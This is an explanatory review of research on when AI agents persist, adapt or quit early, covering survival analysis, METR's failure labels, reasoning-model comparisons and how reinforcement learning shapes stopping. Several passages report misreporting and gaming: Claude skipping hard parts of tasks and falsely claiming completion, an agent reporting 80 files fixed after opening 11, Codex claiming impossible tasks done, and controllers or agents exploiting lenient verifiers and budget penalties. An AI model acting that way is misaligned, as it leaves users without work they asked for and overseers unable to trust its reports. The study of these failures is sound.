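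The method assumes that the censored runs would have gone on to quit at the same rate as the others. A token limit can break this assumption, because floundering agents may write more and reach the limit sooner, and they may also be closer to giving up. If a researcher also treats runs that finish the task as censored, the curve describes how long agents would last if none finished. To find the share of runs that end in quitting, the researcher has to count success as a separate kind of ending.

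Hazard rates also help interpret the PushBench results, because a lower success rate on longer tasks doesn't by itself mean that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. If an agent has the same chance of failing at every item and reaches 50 items on 7 of 9 tasks, it should reach 100 items about (7/9)², or 60%, of the time, which is five or six tasks out of nine. The commercial agents reached 100 items on three, but with only nine tasks the difference could easily be chance.

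Bogdanov and colleagues applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of their marshmallow game, with eight models. They measured failures of consistency rather than quitting, because waiting involves no work or obstacles and taking the marshmallow is a legitimate move. But the same method would work on agent runs, and would show when runs end as well as how often. About 17% of the marshmallow runs ended early, and the timing differed by model. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, the risk of ending early was low and nearly constant throughout the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly failed in the first steps, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk late in the game.

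To separate the effects of different conditions, they fitted the model

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ

where h is the probability of taking the marshmallow at step t if the model hasn't done so before, αₜ is a baseline for that step, X describes the model and the experimental conditions, and β gives the effect of each. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds by 8.65. If an "adult" had a 1% chance of stopping at each step, a "child" would have about 8%. Over 20 steps, 82% of the adults and 19% of the children would wait to the end. Such a large effect from a small change in the prompt suggests that a hazard rate describes a model under particular instructions, and may not hold for the same model elsewhere.

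### Comparison with an optimal switching rule

Researchers can judge whether an agent persisted too long only if they know the value of continuing, which they can calculate in a simple game. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a game from an earlier psychology experiment. The player fills fishing nets, each with a single kind of animal. Each turn, the game offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, while switching to another kind discards its contents. The amounts offered change gradually and sometimes jump, so it can be better to abandon a partly filled net.

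A tree search calculates the advantage of switching at each point, which is negative when staying is better. The indifference point is the advantage at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is 0 for an optimal player and positive for one that persists too long.

People averaged 3.17, so they held on to their nets longer than they should have. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.49, Qwen3 32B 2.67 and GPT-5 4.55. People varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.63, so GPT-5's average isn't unusual for a person. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, averaged −1.68 because it switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, so Molinaro and colleagues couldn't calculate a finite value for it.

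The game also measures persistence separately from what the player does after giving up a goal. Qwen3 and Gemini had similar indifference points, but Qwen3 filled 34 nets on average and Gemini 39. One likely reason is that Qwen3 chose the best alternative in 90% of its switches away from a poor goal, compared with 97% for Gemini.

A player may stay too long because it misjudges the offers, so a high indifference point doesn't necessarily show attachment to a goal. Gemini's resemblance to people may come from its training data, since the human results were public. The models also played a text game without tools. The method is hard to apply to ordinary agent runs because nobody can calculate the optimal moment to abandon a software repair in the same way.

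### When a tool stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tests adaptation instead of persistence. In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 scheduling requests. It has three groups of five tools that all do the same job, but only one group is reliable at a time. The reliable group changes after request 15 and can change again after requests 40 and 65. The agent isn't told when the group changes, but it can infer this because calls to the wrong group return a failure.

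Both models in the experiment settled into a fixed routine within a few requests of each change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to send either nearly all of its calls to the reliable group or almost none. After one sequence of changes, 9 of 16 runs sent at most 20% of their calls to the reliable group. Those runs would count as persistent under a measure based on the share of budget used. When the prompt told the model to reuse tools that succeeded and switch groups after a failure, all eight runs mainly used the reliable group, so the model could evidently switch but often didn't without an instruction.

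Luo and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they read their logs, and call it in-context locking. They support this by reporting that GLM-4.5's next-token choices became more predictable during a run. This is weak evidence, because text also becomes easier to predict when the log keeps repeating the same format.

The other model, MiMo-V2.5, tended to call tools from more than one group for the same request, which shows a problem with the scoring. The test multiplies the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change. With four groups and three changes, an agent that calls one tool from every group for each request scores (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, even though one of its four calls always works and it can complete the request. The low score reflects wasted calls and is weak evidence about whether the agent can adapt.

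## Do reasoning models quit less often than chat models?

Nobody has shown that reasoning models quit less often than earlier chat models, and one early comparison suggests they quit more often. Reasoning models probably do repeat failed actions less often than those chat models did.

### METR's failed runs

METR compared a chat model with a reasoning model in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read a random sample of failed runs by the two models and gave each run one label. The chat model was GPT-4 1106, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo that users had called lazy, and the reasoning model was OpenAI's o1. A later version of the paper adds newer models such as o3 and keeps the table comparing these two.

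| Reason for failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repetition is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.002), but the rise in abandonment is less certain (p ≈ 0.07).

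Part of the rise is also arithmetic. Each run got exactly one label, so when repetition became rare, the other labels' combined share had to grow. Without the repetitive runs, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%). Escaping loops may also give a model more chances to quit, because an agent that loops until it hits its usage limit never submits a bad answer.

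These figures are also shares of failures, so they don't measure how often each model quits across all runs. With METR's percentages, o1 quits more often per run than GPT-4 only if its failure rate is more than about half of GPT-4's.

Kwa and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in abandonment. Because o1 succeeded at more tasks, its failures came on harder ones, and harder tasks may lead any model to give up more often. The result may also reflect peculiarities of o1.

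Their label is also broader than early quitting. It covers agents that gave up partway and submitted a nonsensical answer, and agents that submitted a solution without checking it. In the auth.ts example, an agent that edited the file and finished without rerunning the tests would count as having abandoned the task. In most of METR's tasks, an agent can recover from a single mistake, but it can't take back an answer submitted too early, so unchecked answers are especially likely to end up among the failures.

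The two models also ran in different harnesses, which makes even the fall in repetition harder to interpret. GPT-4's harness asked for one command at a time and executed it. METR used a special harness for o1 because o1 and its preview version had trouble using tools, reacting to feedback and working as agents in general. This harness had the model write a plan, propose three commands based on it, and propose three more that ignored it. The model then scored all six twice, and the harness executed the one with the best average. METR included the second set of three to diversify the model's ideas. An agent that always has six options is presumably less likely to keep repeating one, so the harness may explain part of o1's low repetition count.

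The improvement began before reasoning models. Contractors who read more of METR's logs found that models had become better at recovering from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, a chat model. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the error and then gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another chat model, added code in the wrong place and failed several times to repair the file with a text-editing command, but then rewrote the file from scratch. Reasoning training may have reduced repetition further, but METR's evidence doesn't separate its effect from the general improvement in models between 2023 and 2025.

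### The overthinking study

A study from February 2025 covers many more models and runs, but what it measures is further from quitting. Cuadron and colleagues ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, in the OpenHands harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each log, without access to the outcome, and gave it a score from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. (Cuadron and colleagues give the number of runs as 4,018 in one place and 3,908 in another.)

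The paper reports that reasoning models scored "nearly three times higher" than the others. But the averages in its table are 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for the rest, which is only about 1.6 times as high.

Three patterns raise the score. In analysis paralysis, the agent plans at length and does little. In rogue actions, it issues several commands at once without waiting for the results. The third, premature disengagement, is the one that resembles early quitting. In the example that Cuadron and colleagues gave the scoring model, the environment reports a bad indentation on line 10, and the agent says it has fixed the problem and ends the run without changing anything. That run scores 10, but so does one where the agent makes two edits at once after an error, and one where it keeps reconsidering whether to rewrite the class.

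The average therefore gives at most a loose upper limit on how often agents quit. Under the scoring instructions, a run that ends prematurely should get at least 8 points. The reasoning models averaged 3.5, so no more than about 44% of their runs can have scored that high. For the other models, the limit is about 28%. The true rates of quitting could be anywhere below those limits, and either group could have the higher rate. Premature disengagement also includes both agents that were too confident in their solution and agents that concluded they couldn't find one.

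Because the scale doesn't penalize repetition, a model that went from repeating itself to abandoning tasks, the change METR's counts suggest, would get a higher overthinking score even if it solved the same number of tasks.

The difference between the groups may have little to do with reasoning training itself. The reasoning group includes small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, without reinforcement learning of their own. These averaged 6.7, while Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes averaged 5.0. Sky-T1 was trained to imitate a different reasoning model, but it is in the non-reasoning group. Small models scored high in both groups, perhaps because they have more trouble understanding the environment.

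Reasoning and chat models had similar scores in two fairer comparisons, both between larger models. The first compared R1 with V3, the chat model DeepSeek trained it from. In the second, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored 2.28, and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that R1 did well because its reinforcement learning included little software engineering. If so, agent training might make the behavior worse, but they didn't test this.

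How a model calls its tools mattered about as much as the type of model. When o1 could use its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing them out as text, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of issues it resolved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The drop in score is slightly larger than the gap between the reasoning models and the others.

### One model with more or less reasoning

A better test keeps the model fixed and changes how much it reasons. Cuadron and colleagues did this with o1, whose reasoning effort users can set. At low effort, o1 averaged 2.77 on the overthinking scale and resolved 21.0% of the issues, compared with 2.43 and 29.1% at high effort.

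So the version that reasoned more was more attentive to its environment. That counts against the idea that long reasoning itself makes agents disengage, though the effect is small. Cuadron and colleagues write that the low-effort score was 35% higher, but their averages give 14%. They also call the difference statistically significant, but a simple test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.07, assuming each setting covered the benchmark's 500 tasks once.

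The score does help somewhat to identify which runs go wrong. Choosing the lower-scoring of two low-effort runs raised the share of resolved issues from 21.0% to 27.3%. But that could work because confused agents of any kind get higher scores, and it doesn't show whether those agents quit.

In early 2026, Anthropic unintentionally ran a much larger and less controlled version of this experiment. Claude Code's users were then mostly working with Opus 4.6, a reasoning model, and many complained that it had become worse. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking" in early February, which lets the model decide how much reasoning a task needs. Anthropic also lowered the default effort level a month later.

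The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. She used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn, to check whether the agent had stopped too soon, avoided responsibility for a problem or asked for unnecessary permission. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the hook caught no violations before 8 March and an average of 10 a day from then through the end of the month. The average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

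The stop-hook figures are suggestive, but they don't give a rate of early quitting. They combine three behaviors, and a daily count depends on how much work the agents did that day. The count of zero before 8 March would also not be evidence of anything if Laurenzo only installed the hook around then. The fall in code reading doesn't depend on the hook and is harder to dismiss, although an agent that reads less before editing may still finish its task.

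Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April. It lists three changes to the product, only one of which came early enough to explain when the hook began to fire.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
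| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April |

The lower default effort level came four days before Laurenzo's count began to rise. That fits the idea that less reasoning leads to earlier stopping, although adaptive thinking had arrived a month before, and users could choose a higher effort level. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) lists the attempt to make the model more concise among the causes. That attempt can't have caused what Laurenzo measured, because Anthropic added the instruction in mid-April and her figures for the hook end in March.

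Anthropic's account describes users who found Claude less intelligent after the first change, and forgetful and repetitive after the second. It doesn't mention early stopping, so it doesn't show whether lower effort made the agent quit more often.

The bug is more informative about repetition. The harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context, so the model can see at each step why it made its earlier edits. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the bug made the harness keep only the most recent piece of reasoning for the rest of the session, and the agent continued without a record of its earlier reasons. Users then reported repetition and odd choices of tools. This suggests that a written record of earlier reasoning helps an agent avoid repeating itself, which plausibly explains part of the difference between chat and reasoning models. But the evidence comes from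 users' complaints, not a controlled test.

### Agents that stop and say they are done

Other complaints from 2026 describe models that quit early and falsely report that the work is done. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left out parts of what he had asked for and then claimed to have finished. In a small research project that involved reproducing a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its final report.

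Greenblatt found that the model was most likely to skip the harder parts of a task and the parts whose omission nobody would notice right away. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model often gave excuses, such as that the work was for the future or that there was no time, although he had set no time limit. But when he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. The model evidently had the information it needed to report honestly, so a lost record of the work can't fully explain these cases.

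His account also helps explain how the same model can seem persistent to people who look at how long it worked and lazy to people who look at what it left undone. Opus 4.5 tended to stop near the end of its 200,000-token context. Opus 4.6, with a context of a million tokens, tended to stop at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000. An agent that stops there has done far more work than any chat model did in a single reply in 2023, but it has still quit early if the task is unfinished.

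Greenblatt gives no counts, and he warns that he sees the problem more than usual because he often runs agents on their own for a long time, on very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. He expects much less of this behavior when a person works closely with the agent on ordinary programming. He also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5. He thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his tasks were for these models.

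Nolan's article includes a particularly clear, though secondhand, example. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told her magazine about someone who had asked Claude Code to check and fix 80 files. The agent gave a full report saying it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. Opening a file is easy, so it probably didn't skip the other 69 for lack of ability. It may have lost count, as agents did in PushBench, but its report was false either way.

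Nolan also mentions that in 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that Codex had falsely claimed to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks", such as a request to change code that didn't exist. These are false completions but not necessarily early quitting, because when a task was impossible, Codex should have stopped and said so.

Anthropic presented later models as better in this respect. *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Cherny's claim that the new model "catches its own bugs instead of declaring victory early", but this is a developer's description of its own product and includes no rate of early stopping. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 includes a related test. The testers changed computer tasks so that the intended solution was impossible, for example by asking the model to tag an issue that didn't exist. Opus 4.8 was less likely than any earlier Claude model to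 fake a solution, such as creating the missing issue without telling the user. This suggests greater honesty, but a model that stopped more readily would also improve on this test, so it can't show that Opus 4.8 quits less often when the task is possible.

Sometimes a model quits openly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Alibaba's qwen3.7-max was supposed to complete a multi-stage research task. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it reported that it had completed the first stage, said it was stopping, and added, "Ready for your next instruction." It had proposed a hypothesis but hadn't written or run any code, and it scored zero.

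This ending looks like a habit from conversation. In a chat, it makes sense to finish one stage and wait for the user, but here no user was going to reply. The message accurately described what the model had done, and a harness that re-prompted the model would have made it continue. This one selected example shows that a model from 2026 can stop for much the same reason as a chat assistant, but it doesn't show how common such endings are.

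### What newer failure logs add

More recent studies of failed runs suggest that repetition is still common. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with larger ones on terminal tasks. GPT-5 labeled the failures using categories that Merrill and colleagues had developed. Repeated steps were among the most frequent problems for every model, along with disobeying the task's specification and checking the result poorly. The small models repeated themselves much more often than GLM-5.2, a large model from 2026. These frequencies are again shares of failed runs, but a run could have more than one label, so a fall in repetition wouldn't automatically raise the shares of the other labels as it did in METR's table.

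The gap between small and large models suggests that repetition depends heavily on general capability. A model that can come up with several approaches to a problem has less need to repeat the same one. Capability could also explain some of METR's result, since o1 had advantages over GPT-4 1106 besides its training in reasoning. Small and large models failed to recognize when to end a run about equally often. If that holds more widely, making models more capable may reduce repetition without improving their judgment about when to stop.

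*Terminal-World* (2026) reports both problems in a single terminal agent with 32 billion parameters, based on failed runs that researchers examined by hand. In one run, the agent correctly recognized that its terminal was stuck, but didn't change its approach when its first attempt to escape failed. In another, it had to fix the layout of a document using only words from a list of permitted synonyms. It put in arbitrary shorter words, saw that the layout was now fine and finished the run. The agent had ignored the synonym list and reached what it treated as the goal, though in the log this looks like early quitting. More persistence would have helped only if the agent had used the extra steps to reread the instructions.

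Such studies are hard to combine into a trend because they divide failures differently. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, separates failed runs in which the agent used up its budget from those in which it declared the task complete but failed the verifier's check. The mix differed clearly between the agents tested. An agent that often declares failed tasks complete might be lazy, overconfident or just bad at the task, and METR could have given such runs any of its first three labels.

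The free runs of Luo and colleagues allow a rough comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model. Both stopped early in Sequence Exploration. Gemini kept going longer in the genetics laboratory, but DeepSeek kept going longer in Mystery Grid. The reasoning model therefore didn't consistently persist longer, though two models from different companies can't settle whether reasoning models generally quit less often.

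A direct test would need to compare versions of one model with and without reasoning training, in the same harness and on tasks that both can do. Researchers would need to measure early endings as a share of all runs, not just failed runs, and count repeated actions separately. Without the separate count, a model that has only stopped looping could appear more persistent or, as in METR's table, less persistent.

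## How does training teach a model to continue or to stop?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards finished work, and a model that tries again after a failure finishes more often. Whether training makes a model more persistent therefore depends on how often retries succeed and how much the scoring rules penalize them.

### Why another attempt pays

Suppose that each of an agent's attempts at a fix succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that a test shows it the result. All of the first k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of success within k attempts is

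1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance of solving the task is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.36 with two and 0.67 with five. Suppose a solved task scores 1, an unsolved one scores 0 and extra steps carry no penalty. An agent that stops after a failed attempt is then certain to score 0, so continuing can't lower its score and might raise it.

Without the test, the agent might keep working on a fix that was already correct, break it, and so fail the task.

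Suppose a model does 100 training runs with at most two attempts each, and tries again after half of its first failures. On average, 20 runs succeed on the first attempt. Of the other 80, 40 stop and 40 try again, and 8 of the retries succeed. The average reward is 0.28, so under the simple rule described earlier, every action in a successful run gets a weight of 0.72 and every action in a failed run gets −0.28.

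| After the first failure | Runs | Successes | Average weight of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops | 40 | 0 | −0.28 |
| The model tries again | 40 | 8 | −0.08 |

Both averages are negative because runs that start with a failure do worse than the rest, whatever the model does next. But training discourages stopping more strongly than trying again, and since the two probabilities add up to 1, the model becomes more likely to try again. The change is largest in situations like the ones in these runs, so a model might learn to retry after a failed test without learning to retry after a fruitless web search.

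When a task is impossible, stopping and continuing both score 0, so the update favors neither and the model doesn't learn when to give up. Developers also tend to remove such tasks. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train software agents and retire any task that the model always solves or repeatedly fails, because a group of runs with identical rewards provides no training signal. A model trained this way practices mostly on tasks where continuing can lead to success, which may be one source of over-persistence, though they didn't test for it.

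### One model before and after training

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3 models before and after outcome-based training on tasks with many turns. In one task, DeepCoder-MT, the model has up to 10 turns to submit a program, see the unit test results and revise it. The others involve querying databases (InterCode-SQL), calling software tools (BFCL) and finding a way across a grid (FrozenLake). The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in at least one of eight runs, before and after training.

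| Task | A quarter of the turns | All the turns |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

Training helped on every task when the model had all its turns, but on none when it had a quarter of them. With a quarter of the turns, training lowered all four of the 8-billion-parameter model's scores.

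A program that passes on the tenth turn receives the same reward as one that passes on the first, so the model has no incentive to get the first one right. As expected, the average reward per run rose by 0.331 during training on DeepCoder-MT, while the average quality of single programs fell by 0.097.

Zhu and colleagues then put both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model into identical situations and compared their next actions. At ordinary points in a run, the trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. After a planted error, those figures were 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version also went on to solve 38.5% of the damaged programs, compared with 22.9% for the original.

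So the training taught the model to recover from errors, which is adaptation. But the errors were artificial. On the grid, they were random steps away from the goal, and in the programs, a smaller model had introduced them into the code. An agent may find its own mistakes harder to repair, because it still has the misunderstanding that caused them.

The results are weaker evidence about quitting, because Zhu and colleagues measured success within a limit and didn't report how often the model chose to stop. The trained model may have made the same number of attempts as before and made better use of the later ones.

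The loss under tight limits is avoidable. When the researchers varied the number of turns during training and told the model how many it had, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.1% of the DeepCoder-MT tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. Both figures are higher than with ordinary training.

### Rules that make stopping pay

If a success earns a reward of 1 and each attempt subtracts a penalty c, another attempt is worth making only when its probability of success, p, is greater than c. A penalty of 0.05 favors continuing at p = 0.2 but giving up at p = 0.02. A model that can tell hard tasks from easy ones would then learn to quit on the hard ones first.

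Most length penalties in the literature apply to the amount of text a model writes, not the number of turns it takes. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalizes a software agent when its response in a single turn exceeds 2,048 tokens, so the agent could take fifty short turns without incurring this penalty. The agent is also penalized for invalid actions and certain failed commands, which comes closer to penalizing it for trying. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two other schemes. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit as training goes on, while DAPO subtracts more the further a response runs over. Such schemes are meant to shorten a single response. A model trained to write less may also abandon tasks sooner, but this is a guess.

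A limit on the whole run can give an agent a reason to submit what it has. Liu and colleagues' Arctic-SWE agents score zero if they reach 100 turns or about 131,000 tokens without submitting. Quitting without a solution also scores zero, so the limit gives them no reason to give up. But near the limit, a patch with a 60% chance of passing has an expected score of 0.6 if the agent submits it, and scores zero if one more check uses up the remaining turns or tokens.

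Training can reward a model for giving up when a failure over the budget scores worse than a failure within it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes one scoring rule with this property. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a controller, a model that manages another model's reasoning, can avoid the penalty for exceeding the budget by ending early on questions it hasn't solved. The paper's remedy is to penalize a wrong answer more heavily when more of the budget is left. That should discourage early quitting, but it also rewards the controller for using up the budget on a question that the model can't answer.

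Discounting usually weakens the incentive to continue without reversing it. *WebSeer* (2025) trains a search agent whose score is r × α^T, where r is the quality of the answer, T is the number of submissions and α is at most 1. If α were 0.8, each further submission would reduce the score by a fifth, but a late success would still score higher than a failure. When answers can earn partial credit, resubmitting may lower the score. An agent whose current answer has a quality of 0.6 gains from resubmitting only if it expects the next answer's quality to be above 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

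The retry formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent has misread the bug. If it has, none of its fixes can work, and if it hasn't, each works with probability 0.4. The first attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but five attempts succeed only 46% of the time, compared with 67% if they were independent. After four failures, the fifth attempt has less than a 5% chance, because the failures are evidence that the agent misread the bug. An agent that diagnosed the bug afresh might have a 20% chance again. Outcome rewards would reinforce a fresh diagnosis over a fifth version of the same fix, provided that some of the training runs contain one.

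A lenient verifier removes a model's reason to keep working. Liu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 software tasks that had already passed the usual checks. On 5,351 of the tasks, about 30%, a wrong patch earned full reward. A model that submits its first plausible patch on those tasks earns as much reward as one that keeps working until it fixes the bug. Agents trained with stricter tests did better on new tasks, although they appeared to master fewer of the training tasks. These results fit Greenblatt's observation that Claude skipped parts of a task when nobody would notice right away. They don't show where Claude got the habit, because neither its training tasks nor its rewards are public.

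Reinforcement learning can also make runs shorter. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a search agent's responses got steadily shorter during training while its reward rose. The share of questions it finished within its limits rose from 67.6% to 72.5% on one version of a web-search benchmark and from 58.0% to 63.5% on another. The agent had often failed by running out of budget, so using less of it raised the reward. But accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, less than half the increase in finished questions. Most of the additional finished questions therefore brought no net gain in correct answers, and the agent may have settled for a poor answer on some of them.

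### Learning from examples

Imitation training works without a reward. It uses recorded runs by a teacher, usually a stronger model, and raises the probability that the model does what the teacher did at each point. The model learns to continue after a failure only if the recordings include failures after which the teacher continued, and short, smooth runs contain few of these.

Tuning on human preferences leaves a similar gap, because raters mostly judge single replies. They may like answers that end neatly, which might teach a model to wrap up when it should keep working. They may equally like thoroughness, which might teach it the opposite. Both effects on when agents quit are conjecture, even where tuning demonstrably changes the length of replies.

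Filtering training examples for quality can worsen a shortage of examples of continuing. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, trained a model to ask search questions one at a time until it had the evidence for an answer. In the first stage, the model imitated good decisions. When it had all the evidence, the example showed it stopping. When some evidence was missing, the example was the best of several sampled questions, but only if that question was good enough. Otherwise, there was no example. The model therefore had plenty of examples of stopping, but none of continuing at the points where it was hardest to see what to do next.

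Levy and colleagues added a later training stage that ranked asking above stopping whenever evidence was missing. The rankings came from what the questions retrieved, not from human raters. On two of three benchmarks, the finished model found more of the evidence than the original while asking fewer questions. On the third, it asked half as many questions and found slightly less evidence. The researchers conclude that their training teaches a model what to ask more readily than when to stop.

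### Training on longer runs

The most direct study of training and persistence is *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, from October 2026. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate 59,407 recorded terminal runs by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without reinforcement learning. The study trained four versions on the same runs, each with a different cutoff of about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens per run, so the 4,000-token version was trained on only the beginnings of long runs. Each version made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

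| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times out of eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes after a visible error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Successes without one | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The study concludes that the 4K version persists too little, the 12K version persists productively and the 16K version persists too much. Some of the evidence about the 4K version comes from tasks that force the agent to recover from a failure. In one, the agent has to modernize the build of an old Fortran program, and the build must fail before it can be repaired. The four versions solved this task 2, 3, 3 and 7 times out of eight. On a web-scraping task, the 4K version never recovered after seeing the bug. It either dismissed the faulty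 output as acceptable or edited the final report instead of the corrupted data behind it.

These examples are clearer evidence of better recovery than of greater persistence. On the Fortran task, the 16K version averaged 12.9 episodes per run (an episode is one round of commands and output), fewer than the 8K version's 15.5. Across all tasks, successes without a visible error grew by 59% between the 4K and 16K versions, while successes after a visible error grew by 36%. Longer training examples seem to have made the model better at terminal work in general, but they also gave it more text to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of more text.

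The evidence for over-persistence is mixed. Successful runs averaged 10.8 episodes at 12K and 12.7 at 16K, but part of that increase could come from solving longer tasks. Results on a single task, repairing a software version conflict, give a better comparison. The 16K version solved it every time, in an average of 17.5 episodes. Another version, trained more selectively on the long runs, also solved it every time but averaged 9.9.

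In the earlier example, a task involving the text editor Vim, the 8K version solved two more of its eight attempts than the 16K version and had shorter runs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because differences of one or two successes are treated as noise in the study. The 4K version, which supposedly gives up too soon, had the longest runs on this task, at 28.3 episodes. A model that was never trained on the late part of a run may continue aimlessly there instead of quitting.

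More long examples don't necessarily help. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on terminal runs, found no significant difference when it doubled the maximum training length to about 65,000 tokens. The paper suggests that the very long runs are noisy. In the October study, the order of training mattered more. Training the 8K version further on all the long runs raised the number of successful attempts to 123, compared with 110 for training at 16K from the start. Using only the three quarters of long runs that the 8K version predicted best raised it to 126. Some of the gain may come from the extra training in the second stage.

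So imitation can change how long an agent works and how well it recovers, without outcome rewards. This doesn't show that persistence can arise without such rewards, because DeepSeek-V3.2 may have learned its habits through reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-8B had some reinforcement learning training before the study began. The recordings also included only runs that the teacher had completed, so the student probably saw few examples of an agent rightly giving up.

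### Was backtracking there before?

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and some researchers have attributed this habit to reinforcement learning. *SRPO* (2025), for example, reports that phrases such as "double check" and "another approach" became more frequent during training.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a set of math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. The word mostly came from training data. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 per thousand tokens after the first phase of pretraining to 4.03 after a second phase that included written-out reasoning.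 Reinforcement learning then raised it to 12.68.

Using a word like "Wait" isn't the same as reconsidering, and a model may reconsider without saying so. But there is evidence that reconsidering also begins before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models still in pretraining a piece of faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could notice the mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that self-reflection develops in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues' results support this too. Under the original model, the trained model's single actions were nearly as plausible as the original's own, but the original was much less likely to produce a whole successful run of them. Reinforcement learning seems to make recovery more reliable, using steps that the model could already take.

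More backtracking isn't always better. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) looked at wrong answers from models like o1 and found that many of the early ideas in them were correct, but the model had dropped them before working them out. This can happen even in very long runs, because the model gives up on an approach but keeps working on the task. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that such switching is more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. That may be because hard problems give a model more reasons to switch. Looking only at wrong answers also overstates the problem, because it leaves out cases where a model dropped a correct idea and found another way to the right answer.

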